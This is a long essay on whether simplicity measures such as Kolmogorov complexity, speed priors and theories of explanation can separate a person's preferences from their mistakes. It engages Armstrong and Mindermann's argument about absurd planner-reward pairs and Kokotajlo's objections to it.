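Specifying in detail which behaviour is mistaken takes bits, unless something else determines it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers have recorded hundreds of biases. Suppose a thousand kinds of circumstance affect what people do, and a hundred of them lead to mistakes. Listing those hundred takes about 470 bits, the same as listing the commuter's hundred bus days in a thousand. The indifferent pair needed only 216 bits in Python beyond the program for the policy.

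The early version of the paper turns this into a theorem. For each situation s, it defines

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a),

where the maximum is over all available actions a. B is the reward for what the person does minus the best immediate reward she could have had. It is 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and −1 everywhere for the anti-greedy pair.

Now let ℓ be the length of the shortest code for an object, and C a constant. Anyone who has the sensible pair (p, R) can compute both π and B from it, so

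ℓ(p, R) ≥ ℓ(π, B) − C.

The three absurd pairs have length at most ℓ(π) + 4C. If we assume that

ℓ(π, B) > ℓ(π) + 5C,

then ℓ(p, R) is greater than ℓ(π) + 4C, and the sensible pair is longer than all three.

The proof is correct, but nearly everything in dispute is in its last assumption, which amounts to saying that the record of mistakes remains complex even for someone who knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a simple way of getting from π to B would undermine the theorem. A reviewer of their conference submission called the assumption strong and "not justified in the paper", and suspected that they had chosen the number 5 to make the proof work. The reviewer found their explanation convincing after reading their response, but the published version has a conjecture where the submission had a theorem.

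B is also a rough measure of mistakes, because it counts only immediate rewards. A woman who saves for retirement gives up some pleasure every payday, and B records a shortfall each time even if she saves the right amount. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a perfectly rational planner would have such shortfalls. Part of B's complexity therefore comes from planning ahead, which is not a bias.

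### Whether the extra information needs extra bits

Armstrong explained the argument to Kokotajlo by comparing two files, each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into one image, and the second unpacks into that image plus a second, complicated one. If the two images are at least slightly independent, the second file must be larger. The shared image represents the policy, and the extra image represents the record of mistakes.

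Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needed to show. If the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, the second file need not be noticeably larger than the first.

How many bits a second image adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose the first is a computer-drawn picture of a landscape and the second is a map of how far each point is from the viewer. The two look different, and no simple adjustment turns one into the other. But the shortest file for the picture may well contain a description of the landscape and a program that draws it. Drawing the picture requires the distances, so the map adds hardly any bits. If the second image were a photograph of a cat, it would add many.

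The chain rule, by which complexities add, shows where Armstrong and Kokotajlo disagree, though neither used it. It implies that, up to a constant, a pair is longer than the behaviour π only by K(p, R | π*), the information needed to pick out the pair given π*, the shortest program for π. For the absurd pairs, this excess is at most a few hundred bits in a language like Python. For the sensible pair, it is also near zero according to the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, but large according to Conjecture 9. Nobody has proved either claim.

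The chain rule cannot settle which of two pairs is simpler when they are close in complexity, because its constant may be as large as the difference between them. We can still use it to work out what each side would have to show. If the shortest program for a woman's behaviour, π*, consists of a planner, a reward and a command to apply the planner to the reward, then both parts can be copied from it. The excess is then only the length of the copying instruction, and the record of mistakes follows from the parts. If the shortest program is organised in some other way, the planner and the reward may need a long description of their own.

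Kokotajlo also warned that a description with more information is not necessarily longer. The phrase "twenty 9s" is shorter than a row of twenty 9s, even though it also contains information about how to spell "twenty". Armstrong replied that he was considering only what follows from the planner and the reward as functions, not what is inside the programs. The distinction is fair, because the spelling belongs to the description, while the mistakes follow from the planner and reward themselves. But it does not show that the record of mistakes is independent of π*.

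### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A second reason for the conjecture is that the sensible pair depends on human judgements, which could have been different. Some people would call it a mistake to pay more for wine with a famous label, while others would say the buyer enjoys the label. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that the split into planner and reward is not a natural fact about the world. He compared it to the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it. If people draw that boundary for their own purposes, there is little reason to expect the shortest program to contain it.

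Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He expects better theories of the brain to explain behaviour with many components that do not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to argue about which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

Suppose π* has 30 such components, and each could belong to either the planner or the reward. Stating which ones belong to the reward takes at most about 30 bits, so the sensible split would have a small excess. But the same limit applies to all of the roughly one billion possible splits. The two that are easiest to state put every component in the planner or every component in the reward, and they closely resemble the indifferent and greedy pairs, respectively.

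However, human judgements are also part of human behaviour. A complete policy includes what the woman would answer if asked whether it was a mistake to let her social security number affect the price. Her judgements are therefore already in π, and a program could look them up. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about which behaviour is irrational, and that their judgements, though noisy, are not random.

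A program could use those answers to build a planner and a reward that agree with them as far as possible. It would need instructions about which questions to ask and which answers to accept. Suppose these instructions fill a page of 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits. The resulting pair's excess would be at most about 16,000 bits, which is tiny compared with a complete human policy but far more than the 216 bits for the indifferent pair.

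This intermediate case seems quite plausible. It would mean that nearly all the information in the sensible pair was already in the person's behaviour, as Kokotajlo's reply suggests. But the absurd pairs could still be thousands of bits shorter, and an observer who relied on length alone would choose one of them.

### A recipe nobody has found

The third ground is that philosophers and economists have long tried to infer people's wants from their behaviour, and nobody has found a simple method. Armstrong argued that this failure would be surprising if the record of mistakes followed simply from the policy. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists have not finished their work either, and that they do not try every possible set of laws in order of length.

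The failed search is weaker evidence than it looks, because a short program can be extremely hard to find or run. If we know π and the length of its shortest program, we can find a program of that length by running all candidates side by side until one outputs π. These instructions fit on a few lines, but nobody could carry them out for a human. A recipe that began this way and then copied out the planner and the reward would be simple in Kolmogorov's sense, but economists could work for centuries without discovering its output.

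Economists also have only fragments of anyone's policy. Armstrong is surely right that no elementary operation on a policy, such as adding a minus sign, produces a good record of mistakes. But many short programs are not elementary in this sense.

### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo's most general objection was that the argument proves too much, since it would also count against using Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions:

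laws(initial conditions) = everything that happens.

This equation has absurd solutions too. The initial conditions could be empty and the laws a complete list of events, or the initial conditions could contain the list and the laws do nothing. In both cases, the list can be encoded as the shortest program that generates the events, so these solutions are at most slightly longer than the shortest one. But few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity doesn't help in finding the laws of nature.

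He also argued that the true laws of physics would probably take at least a page of code, but that their length is no reason to doubt they are part of the shortest explanation. Similarly, human psychology can be enormously complicated and the sensible pair can still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour.

One participant in the discussion replied that physicists can predict events without choosing the right split, just as we can predict behaviour without separating wants from mistakes. The split matters for *counterfactuals*, which are questions about what would have happened under other conditions. For example, Kokotajlo had already asked whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. To answer, we change the initial conditions and apply the laws again. If the "laws" are only a list of what happened, changing the conditions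 has no effect, and we would wrongly conclude that publishing the codes is safe.

The same participant doubted that a literal search for the shortest solution would handle counterfactuals correctly even in physics, and argued that if it did, it would be because nature really works by simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. The participant would be "astonished" if human behaviour really came from a reward in the head that people try to maximise. Kokotajlo agreed that simplicity may be more useful in physics, but thought Armstrong and Mindermann had given no argument for this intuition.

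Another participant suggested a clearer difference between the laws of physics and a planner. The laws of physics turn each state of the world into the next, so the history of the world contains many examples of their inputs and outputs. A planner turns a reward into a complete policy. We see only one policy and never see the reward, so we don't have even one complete example of a planner's input and output.

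A "law" that only lists the positions of one swinging pendulum will fail when someone releases the pendulum from a different height. To test a planner in the same way, we would have to give the woman a different reward, know what it was, and watch how she acted. Changing only her environment would not be enough, as with the man and the bakery.

The absurd pairs also differ from the sensible one in some of their counterfactuals. They correctly predict what the woman would do if the launch codes appeared on the internet. They are wrong only about what she would do if she wanted something else or stopped making mistakes, and a machine built to help her has to predict what she would do without the mistakes.

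### Invisible angels

Armstrong draws another contrast with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, where he imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over the angel theory, because the two make the same predictions. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but the choice makes no practical difference, since an engineer could use either theory to calculate an orbit.

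Evidence also cannot distinguish between two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour. But a machine that tried to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it used.

One commenter offered several examples. If a machine assumes that people are always rational, it will infer that a drunk man who knocks over his friend's dresser had planned to do so. If it allows for mistakes, it may infer that a woman would prefer to drink less coffee but cannot wake up without it. But it could also infer that people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it, because someone who tried it would probably behave as if they wanted more.

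One commenter found an exception to the claim that the choice is irrelevant in physics. Someone who cared about angels might act differently if she believed they existed, even though she expected the same observations. This exception helps explain why the choice matters for preferences. A machine designed to satisfy a person's reward is like someone who cares about angels, because its task depends on the part of the theory that observation cannot test.

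The angels example shows why the right split matters, but not whether that split is the shortest. Armstrong separately asserts that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational. This would be false if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis were true.

### Excluding the absurd pairs by hand

Armstrong told Kokotajlo that the three standard absurd pairs did not worry him much in themselves, because two bits of information, which can pick one option out of four, would be enough to rule them out. But other pairs nearly as absurd would then take their place. For example, the woman who drinks tea at work and coffee at home could be greedy at work and indifferent at home. The more of these pairs we rule out, the more information we need, and Armstrong expected that by the end we would have written down the sensible pair ourselves.

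The number of pairs we would have to rule out depends on the sensible pair's excess length. There are fewer than 2^(d+1) programs of at most d bits, so fewer than 2^(d+1) pairs can have an excess of d bits or less. If the sensible pair had an excess of 10 bits, at most 2,046 other pairs would be as short or shorter, and someone could in principle check them all. If its excess were 16,000 bits, there could be more such pairs than atoms in the universe.

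The participant who doubted the comparison with physics also argued that if N pairs have about the same length, the chance that the correct one is the shortest is about one in N. Kokotajlo replied that the shortest pair is not a random choice, because a theory with a pointless twist takes longer to describe than the theory alone. This is a good answer for pairs that we can only describe by first describing the sensible one, but it does not apply to pairs that use π* directly, unless π* itself contains the sensible pair.

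Restricting the candidates from the start makes the problem much easier. Owain Evans and colleagues simulated agents moving around a grid with vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops, then inferred the agents' planners and preferences from their behaviour. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this worked reasonably well, but Evans and colleagues considered only six planners. There were three kinds of agent, each with one version that knew which restaurants were open and one that was unsure. One kind was rational apart from random noise, one gave in to nearby doughnuts without expecting to, and one gave in but knew that it would.

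Naming one of six planners takes less than three bits, and none of the six was anti-rational. Even then, some results showed only that the agent either made very noisy choices or was unaware of its own inconsistency. The researchers had excluded the absurd planners from the list themselves, so the study does not show that simplicity would have excluded them.

### The conspicuous donor

Kokotajlo's best example in favour of simplicity is a man who gives a little money to the poor, makes sure that people see him do it, and chooses ineffective charities. One explanation is that he wants the poor to be better off, but various weaknesses prevent him from giving more, giving quietly or choosing better charities. Another is that he wants to convince other people, and himself, that he cares about the poor. Both explanations fit his behaviour, but the second is much simpler. Many of us would use something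 like Occam's razor to conclude that he does not really care.

The example shows that simplicity can help us choose between two ordinary explanations, but the result may change when we look at more tasks. Suppose the wish to help the poor takes 20 bits to describe and each of the three weaknesses takes 25, for a total of 95 bits, while the wish to seem generous takes 50 bits. If we look only at his donations, the cynical explanation is 45 bits shorter.

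Suppose he also skips the gym and picks a pension without comparing the options. A planner that explains this will already include a preference for spending now and a dislike of research, so these two weaknesses take no extra bits when we explain his donations. The charitable explanation needs only 45 bits, for the wish to help the poor and the weakness for being seen, and is now 5 bits shorter than the cynical one.

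More information about his policy could also distinguish between the explanations. If he would give nothing when nobody could find out, the charitable explanation would have to attribute yet another weakness to him. A secret donation would count less clearly against the cynical explanation, because Kokotajlo's version of it includes the man's wish to believe he is generous.

The example also leaves out the absurd pairs, such as one in which the donor wants nothing at all, or one in which he wants to do exactly what he does. We ignore these pairs when we judge our acquaintances, so our success with the remaining pairs is little evidence about whether the sensible pair is the shortest of all.

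### If the hypothesis is true

The ten-task example shows what would follow if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis were true. In it, the biased planner with short rewards was about 216 bits shorter than the indifferent planner built from it. If each extra bit of length halves a pair's probability, as is usually assumed, the sensible pair is about 2^216 times as probable as the indifferent one. Kokotajlo is therefore right that the absurd pairs can be nearly as short as the shortest pair and still be far less probable.

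But even if the hypothesis is true, the mirrored pair (−p, −R) is at most c bits longer than the sensible pair, and the difference may be only the few bits needed for the minus signs. The landscape picture has a similar ambiguity, because a hill lit from the left can look the same from above as a hollow lit from the right, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

Kokotajlo objected that if Occam's razor cannot distinguish a theory from its double negation, it should fail everywhere, which it plainly does not. In physics, however, a theory with two minus signs that cancel gives the same predictions as the original, so it hardly matters which one we use. With preferences, the minus signs cancel only in the predicted behaviour, so a machine that takes just the reward from the mirrored pair gets one with the opposite sign.

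## Whether a different complexity measure would help

The results about absurd pairs all measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program in some reasonable language, so the problem might be the measure. A better language might require long programs for the absurd pairs. The observer could also count the steps a program takes to run, or measure the complexity of the planner and the reward separately.

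### Choosing the language

By the invariance theorem, the lengths of an object's shortest programs in two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), gives the example of a string of a million coin tosses. In an ordinary language, the shortest program for it almost certainly takes about a million bits. We can define a new language in which the program "0" prints this string, and "1" followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The new language can still express every computation, but the string now takes one bit, and every other object takes at most one bit more than before.

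The same trick works for planners and rewards. Suppose a woman's policy takes 50,000 bits in an ordinary language and the sensible planner-reward pair takes 60,000. The mirrored pair takes three bits more than the sensible pair, for its minus signs, and the indifferent pair takes 216 bits more than the policy.

| Language | Sensible pair | Mirrored pair | Indifferent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60,000 | 60,003 | 50,216 |
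| "0" prints the sensible pair | 1 | 60,004 | 50,217 |
| "0" prints the mirrored pair | 60,001 | 1 | 50,217 |

Armstrong and Mindermann use a definition of a reasonable language that excludes both new languages. But a language that also lets programmers use the name "0" inside longer programs can meet it, and whichever pair has that name is still the shortest. That pair is a few bits shorter than its mirror image and a few hundred bits shorter than the indifferent pair.

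*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why the invariance theorem doesn't prevent this. For any two languages fixed in advance, the complexities per recorded choice converge as the record gets longer. But the difference "can be literally anything" if we fix the object first and then choose the languages. A person's planner and reward are a fixed object, so an observer who can still choose the language can get any answer.

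Müller tried to identify natural languages without relying on taste. He reasoned that unnatural ones are hard to imitate. The new language imitates the ordinary one by putting a "1" in front of each program, but the ordinary language needs the million-bit string to imitate the new one. He therefore imagined a random walk among universal computers, each corresponding to a language. At each step, the current computer receives a random bit and may turn into a different computer, which treats everything after that bit as its whole input. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer, those shares could serve as weights, and a weighted average over all computers would not depend on any one of them.

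No such stable shares exist. Müller constructed an infinite sequence of universal computers in which the walk moves from the i-th computer to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). A walk that starts at the beginning of this sequence has at least a 28 per cent chance of following it forever.

Some smaller sets of computers have stable shares, but Müller proved that none of these sets is uniquely natural. Renaming the outputs of all the computers in a set gives another set that works equally well. He compares this to describing a box of gas, where one can list either the positions or the velocities of the particles first. He thinks every attempt to remove the dependence on language will fail for this reason. His argument for this is an analogy, not a theorem, but it seems persuasive.

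One possible renaming swaps every planner-reward pair with its mirror image. If a set of computers has stable shares and stays the same under this renaming, one of Müller's theorems implies that each pair has exactly the same probability as its mirror image. Averaging over languages would then remove the sensible pair's accidental three-bit lead, but it would make wanting to be healthy and wanting to be unhealthy equally probable.

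### What successful prediction can justify

Supporters of Occam's razor sometimes defend a universal measure of simplicity by its results. Solomonoff's theory of prediction mixes the forecasts of all the predictors in a very large class. If predictor i has weight w(i) and gives probability Pᵢ(x) to a record x, the mixture gives it

M(x) = Σ w(i) Pᵢ(x) ≥ w(i) Pᵢ(x).

The mixture therefore uses at most −log₂ w(i) more bits than predictor i to encode the record, however long the record is. For a predictor with a weight of 1/1,024, this limit is ten bits.

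Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's guarantee of good predictions depends only on every predictor having some positive weight. The weights are usually described as favouring short programs, but the guarantee would still hold if some long programs had larger weights than short ones. He therefore denies that the theory proves simplicity leads to good predictions, and concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

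The ideal mixture is also uncomputable, and any computable approximation loses the guarantee. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that supporters therefore have no good answer to the problem of language. They can say that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, or that we can use computable approximations, but not both, because different approximations do not always converge. Sterkenburg suspects that an argument for a single most natural language would really be an argument for particular assumptions about the world.

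Even a perfect defence of this kind would not help distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, because the guarantee concerns only predictions, and all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) defend simplicity in another way. Two commuters notice that a bus runs in every second 12-hour period, which they record as 010101. Sally expects the pattern to continue. Lisa notices that the record also matches the first six binary digits of 43/128, and predicts that the bus will run once more and then stop. Both theories fit, so Lisa needs something besides the evidence to choose between them. Someone who ranks theories in advance can work down the list, discarding each one that fails, until she reaches the true one.

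Gilboa and Samuelson accept that the ranking could come from plausibility or social norms instead of simplicity, as long as there is a ranking and evidence can correct it. But evidence never corrects a ranking of planner and reward pairs, so an observer who ranks the mirrored pair just above the sensible one will never move on to the sensible one.

### The language people already think in

Most people easily see that the woman who skips the gym wants to be fit. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that this ease is misleading. People have a *theory of mind*, a capacity to understand others in terms of what they want and believe, which they can't switch off. The split into wants and mistakes is simple only given this theory.

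In terms of description length, people use a language in which the sensible pair is short. The sensible pair takes 10,000 more bits than the policy. Suppose 9,950 of those bits describe this theory of mind. In a language with the theory built in, the sensible pair takes 50,050 bits, which is less than the indifferent pair's 50,216. Someone who thinks in such a language will feel that simplicity alone has picked out the right answer, although the result depends on the 9,950 bits of knowledge about people built into the language.

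Describing many people at once would not recover those bits. A program would need to state the theory only once, but it could also state the recipe for the indifferent pair once and apply it to everyone, and the sensible pairs would still need another 50 bits per person.

Armstrong and Mindermann think theory of mind is like social skill, which comes easily to people but is very hard to spell out for a computer (an instance of *Moravec's paradox*). If so, researchers couldn't add it to an ordinary programming language with a short piece of code. People's theories of mind also differ somewhat. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The language's designer would have to decide whose explanations to build in.

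This doesn't make it wrong to use such a language. A doctor who assumes that her patients want to be well is probably right, but her assumption is a claim about people, and calling it a choice of language makes it harder to notice.

### Counting the running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A program of 300 bits counts as simple even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include time. Let a be a program for the planner, b a program for the reward, and t the number of steps needed to work out the behaviour when a runs on b. Then

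Kt(p, R) = min (|a| + |b| + log₂ t),

KT(p, R) = min (|a| + |b| + t),

where the minimum is over all programs for p and R. Kt derives from work by Leonid Levin in 1984. Under Kt, doubling the running time adds one bit. Under KT, every single step adds one.

| Pair of programs | Total length | Steps | Length plus log₂ t | Length plus t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short but slow | 300 bits | 2⁴⁰ | 340 | about 1.1 trillion |
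| Long but fast | 5,000 bits | 1,000 | 5,010 | 6,000 |

Counting time might penalise the greedy pair, because computing its reward for a single action means running the whole policy. With 100 actions, the greedy planner runs the policy 100 times to make one choice. Compared with running the policy once, this adds less than seven bits under Kt, but 99 million under KT if the policy takes a million steps.

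In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann show how to avoid the extra runs. They put each of the two programs inside a *wrapper*, a small program that controls how another one runs. The first wrapper, W, turns the policy's program into a program for the reward. Given a situation and an action, it runs the policy and returns 1 if the policy picks that action and 0 if not. The second, W′, wraps the greedy planner and checks whether the reward program has the form "W around some policy". If it does, W′ runs the policy once and returns the action it picks. If not, W′ runs the ordinary greedy planner.

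For the woman who drinks tea at work and coffee at home, the ordinary greedy planner runs her policy twice at work, once to score tea and once to score coffee. The wrapped planner reads the reward's code, detects that it only checks what the policy would do, and runs the policy directly. It always gives the same answer as the greedy planner but takes hardly longer than the policy. The same method works for the anti-greedy pair.

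This requires an extra assumption, that a planner may read the source code of a program that computes the reward. In the original set-up, a planner is a function of the reward itself and cannot depend on how it is written. The assumption is questionable for people, since it is unclear what it would mean for someone to read the code of her own wants. If we reject it, the greedy and anti-greedy pairs can become very complex under KT.

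However, the argument about the indifferent pair doesn't need the assumption. The pair's planner doesn't use the reward, so it takes about as long to run as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch their proof, but this part of it is simple, and one absurd pair that runs this quickly is enough for the problem to remain.

Their proposition does not cover the mirrored pair. Flipping signs while the program runs would add a few steps for every score it computes, which could matter under KT. But a programmer can usually avoid these steps by writing a planner that looks for the lowest score and a reward with its signs already reversed, so that the two pairs take about the same time to run.

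### Flaming letters

Kokotajlo still thought that something like a *speed prior*, which gives more probability to programs that are both short and fast, would suit the study of minds better than length alone. A brain is finite and has limited time to make choices, so a program chosen without regard to its running time may be nothing like it.

In his extreme example, a universe with fairly simple laws might develop intelligent beings who run enormous simulations, including one of our universe, and then write out Kokotajlo's policy in flaming letters. The instruction "run this universe until big flaming letters appear, then read out the policy" would be a very short program for his behaviour, but it would reveal nothing about how he makes decisions.

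The example adapts a broader argument that beings inside simulated universes could manipulate anyone who bases decisions on the shortest program. If an observer wanted a planner and a reward as well as a policy, the beings could write down whichever pair suited them. All this is very speculative. One critic of the broader argument pointed out that it depends on how many short programs simulate such universes, and that no one in the discussion had tried to estimate this number.

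A complexity measure that counts running time can still favour the flaming letters. Suppose their program takes 3,000 bits and 10²⁰⁰ steps, while a faithful model of Kokotajlo's mind takes 50,000 bits and 10¹⁵ steps. Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the flaming letters are still simpler, at 3,664 to 50,050. The model of his mind is far simpler under KT, which adds the running time itself.

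But KT may count time too heavily. A plain table of a billion bits that gives each of his choices within a few thousand steps would score about a billion, far better than a model that runs for 10¹⁵ steps. A list of what he does could therefore score better than any account of how he decides. We could count time more heavily than Kt and less heavily than KT, but someone would have to choose the rate, and the result could depend on it.

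When Armstrong pointed to the appendix, Kokotajlo agreed that the argument, if it worked at all, would also apply to a speed prior. He doubted that it worked, because the sensible pair might be the best way to generate the policy once we count time as well as length. This possibility is the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis with a different measure, and he did not claim to know whether it was true. A speed prior seems a good way to exclude slow and irrelevant programs for a policy, but any fast program for the policy gives an indifferent pair that is almost as fast.

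### Measuring the planner and the reward separately

Other proposals still measure complexity by program length but limit the planner or the reward on its own. The example again assumes that the woman's policy takes 50,000 bits, and that the sensible pair's 60,000 bits are made up of 35,000 for the planner and 25,000 for the reward. The table leaves out a few hundred bits of connecting code.

| Pair | Planner | Reward |
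|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| Indifferent | 50,000 | 0 |
| Greedy or anti-greedy | 0 | 50,000 |
| Divided program | 25,000 | 25,000 |

If we count only the complexity of the reward, the indifferent pair is simplest, because a reward of zero everywhere is as short as a reward can be. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are simplest if we count only the planner, because their planners only search for the highest or lowest score.

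Giving the two lengths different weights doesn't help either. The planner and the reward together must contain enough information to produce the policy, so their lengths add up to at least about 50,000 bits. The weighted total is lowest when all of that information is in the part with the lower weight. If planner bits count half as much as reward bits, the indifferent pair scores 25,000 and the sensible pair 42,500. With the weights reversed, the greedy pair scores 25,000 and the sensible pair 47,500.

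Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three standard absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann respond that a mixture of these pairs can still meet the requirement. For example, a planner can be greedy when a person is at work and indifferent when she is at home. The reward then contains her behaviour at work, and the planner contains her behaviour at home. Moving the boundary between the two can divide the complexity in any proportion, including equally.

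The mixture has a weakness that they don't discuss. If she behaves similarly at work and at home, both parts may need most of the same 50,000 bits. Their separate complexities could then add up to nearly 100,000 bits, and the sensible pair would have the lower total.

The pair in the last row of the table avoids this. Its planner contains the first 25,000 bits of the program for her policy, and its reward encodes the other 25,000 as a series of high and low scores. The planner reads the scores as bits, joins the two halves and runs the result. The planner and the reward are equally long, and together they are hardly longer than the policy, but the reward is meaningless as an account of what she wants.

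We also have no reason to expect a person's wants to be as complex as her way of pursuing them. In the ten-task example, the biased planner took 400 bits and each reward took 17, so a strict version of the rule would have excluded the best explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that most proposals of this kind they have heard came from a wish to escape their result, not from a principled understanding of planners and rewards. Reversing the signs changes each length by only a few bits, so the mirrored pair will meet almost any limits on the two lengths that the sensible pair meets.

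## Where explanation asks for more than a short description

The description of the woman who wants to be healthy is about as long as the description of her mirror image, however an observer measures length. Perhaps length is the wrong thing to measure, since people who ask why she skipped the gym rarely want the shortest possible record of her visits. They may want to know what skipping the gym has in common with other things she does, what would have made her go, or why they should have expected her to stay at home. Philosophers have built theories of explanation around each of these questions.

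### Understanding as compression

The case for compression comes from philosophers who see explanation as *unification*, which means showing that apparently separate facts depend on one another. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher argued in 1989 that a good theory lets us derive many different facts by reusing a few patterns of argument. A planner with a single bias does well by both standards, since one habit accounts for missed workouts, overspending and a late tax return.

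Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, claims that to understand something is to compress information about it in a mentally useful way. On this view, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. He measures the description's length with a two-part code.

One of his examples is a fellow student who memorised a long proof in logic so he could write it down quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten a single step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the structure of the proof and the rules of the system, and can work out the rest. Similarly, an observer who had memorised all the gym-goer's past choices would have no idea what she would do next, while one who knew her wants and her bias could work it out.

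Some ways of compressing information don't help anyone understand it. A rule for a run of similar symbols would make the memorised proof slightly shorter but no clearer. Wilkenfeld replies to this objection that people hardly ever compress proofs this way, and that the kinds of compression they find useful generally do improve understanding. This seems plausible, but it makes understanding depend on how human minds work, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour may be of no use to a human reader. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) keeps the link with compression but adds that understanding has a holistic structure, which it models as a graph.

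Wilkenfeld's definition also requires the information to be useful for the purpose at hand. Someone who wants to help the gym-goer needs to know which of her choices were mistakes. The indifferent pair generates all her choices from a short description, but it implies that she never makes a mistake. If she does make mistakes, an observer who relies on this pair understands her less well than one who uses the sensible pair. But her behaviour doesn't show whether she makes mistakes, so we can't use the definition to choose between the pairs.

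### What would have happened otherwise

In James Woodward's 2003 account, a causal explanation must describe what would happen under *interventions*, which compression does not guarantee. An intervention changes one thing in a way that can affect a second thing only through the first.

The commuter shows how this can conflict with description length. The rule that she takes the bus when it rains needed 30 bits, plus 53 bits to list the five days it got wrong. Suppose she decides by looking at the sky, and takes an umbrella whenever she sees rain. The weather station is across town and misses a few showers, so her umbrella predicts whether she takes the bus better than the weather record does. A rule that she takes the bus when she carries an umbrella might also need 30 bits, but only another 29 to list the two days it got wrong.

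The umbrella rule is therefore shorter overall, at 59 bits compared with 83 for the rain rule. But she would still take the tram if a friend handed her an umbrella on a dry morning, and she would still take the bus in the rain if she had left her umbrella at work. By Woodward's standard, the rain rule explains her choices, while the umbrella rule only predicts them.

Compatible planner-reward pairs can make different predictions about how a person would act if her wants were changed, but not if her surroundings were changed. If a drug removed the gym-goer's wish to be fit but left her impatience alone, she would stop joining gyms on the sensible reading but carry on as before on the indifferent one, because there her planner ignores her wants.

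If she stopped joining gyms, this would seem to refute the indifferent reading, but someone could defend it by claiming that the drug had changed her planner. The mirrored reading can be kept without that claim, because on it the drug removed a wish to be unfit, and her planner, which works against her wants, would produce exactly the same change in behaviour. Woodward's account helps explain why the indifferent pair seems empty. But we can't test a claim about her wants by changing them until we know which part of her contains them and whether that part represents what she wants or its opposite.

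### How much surprise a hypothesis removes

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, ask how strong an explanation is without first settling what makes it an explanation. In their view, a hypothesis h is a powerful explanation of a fact e if it makes e much less surprising. For example, a prehistoric earthquake makes it less surprising that certain layers of rock are deformed. Their measure is

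E(e, h) = [Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | ¬e)] / [Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | ¬e)],

where ¬e means that e is false. The score is 1 if h guarantees e, 0 if h makes no difference to e, and −1 if h rules e out. By Bayes' theorem, it can also be written as

E(e, h) = (r − 1) / (r + 1),

where r is the factor by which h multiplies the odds of e.

Suppose the gym-goer misses a prepaid session with a trainer, which she does only one time in ten. One hypothesis is that it was cold that day. A longer one is that it was cold and her car had broken down. The lengths and probabilities are invented.

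| | It was cold | It was cold and her car had broken down |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hypothesis | 10 bits | 25 bits |
| Probability of missing the session | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bits to record that she missed it | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Total length | 12.3 bits | 25.3 bits |
| Explanatory power | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The cold multiplies the odds of a missed session by 2.25, while the cold and the broken car together multiply them by 36. The shorter hypothesis has the shorter total length but explains much less. More data may remove this conflict. If the cold weather lasted, the car stayed broken and she kept missing sessions, the longer hypothesis would save two bits per session and have the shorter total length from the eighth session onwards.

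Explanatory power is a poor guide to what we should believe, because it doesn't depend on how plausible the hypothesis is. Suppose a woman misses a session. The hypothesis that a stranger locked her in the house gets the maximum score of 1 on Schupbach and Sprenger's measure, because it would make her absence certain. They also require that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis leaves its score unchanged, so "It was cold, and Napoleon was born in Corsica" explains her absence as well as "It was cold" does. Description length handles both cases better, because the stranger and Napoleon each take extra bits to describe.

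The measure also can't separate wants from mistakes. A hypothesis's score on a fact depends only on the probability it assigns to that fact. All compatible pairs of wants and mistakes assign the same probability to everything a person does, so they get the same score.

Schupbach and Sprenger apply their measure only to hypotheses that we already know to be explanations. This restriction might exclude the absurd pairs, but we would then need a separate account of what counts as an explanation. *Causal Explanatory Power* proposes a revised measure that also determines whether a cause explains its effect at all. Researchers still disagree about the right formula. Schupbach and Sprenger have defended theirs against a rival by Crupi and Tentori, partly with experimental results.

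### Combining simplicity with other values

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that the various things people value in explanations are parts of a single calculation. If x is a set of facts x₁, x₂ and so on, the probability of an explanation h given those facts is

log₂ P(h | x) = Σ log₂ P(xᵢ | h) + log₂ [P(x | h) / Π P(xᵢ | h)] + log₂ T(h) + log₂ C(h) + constant.

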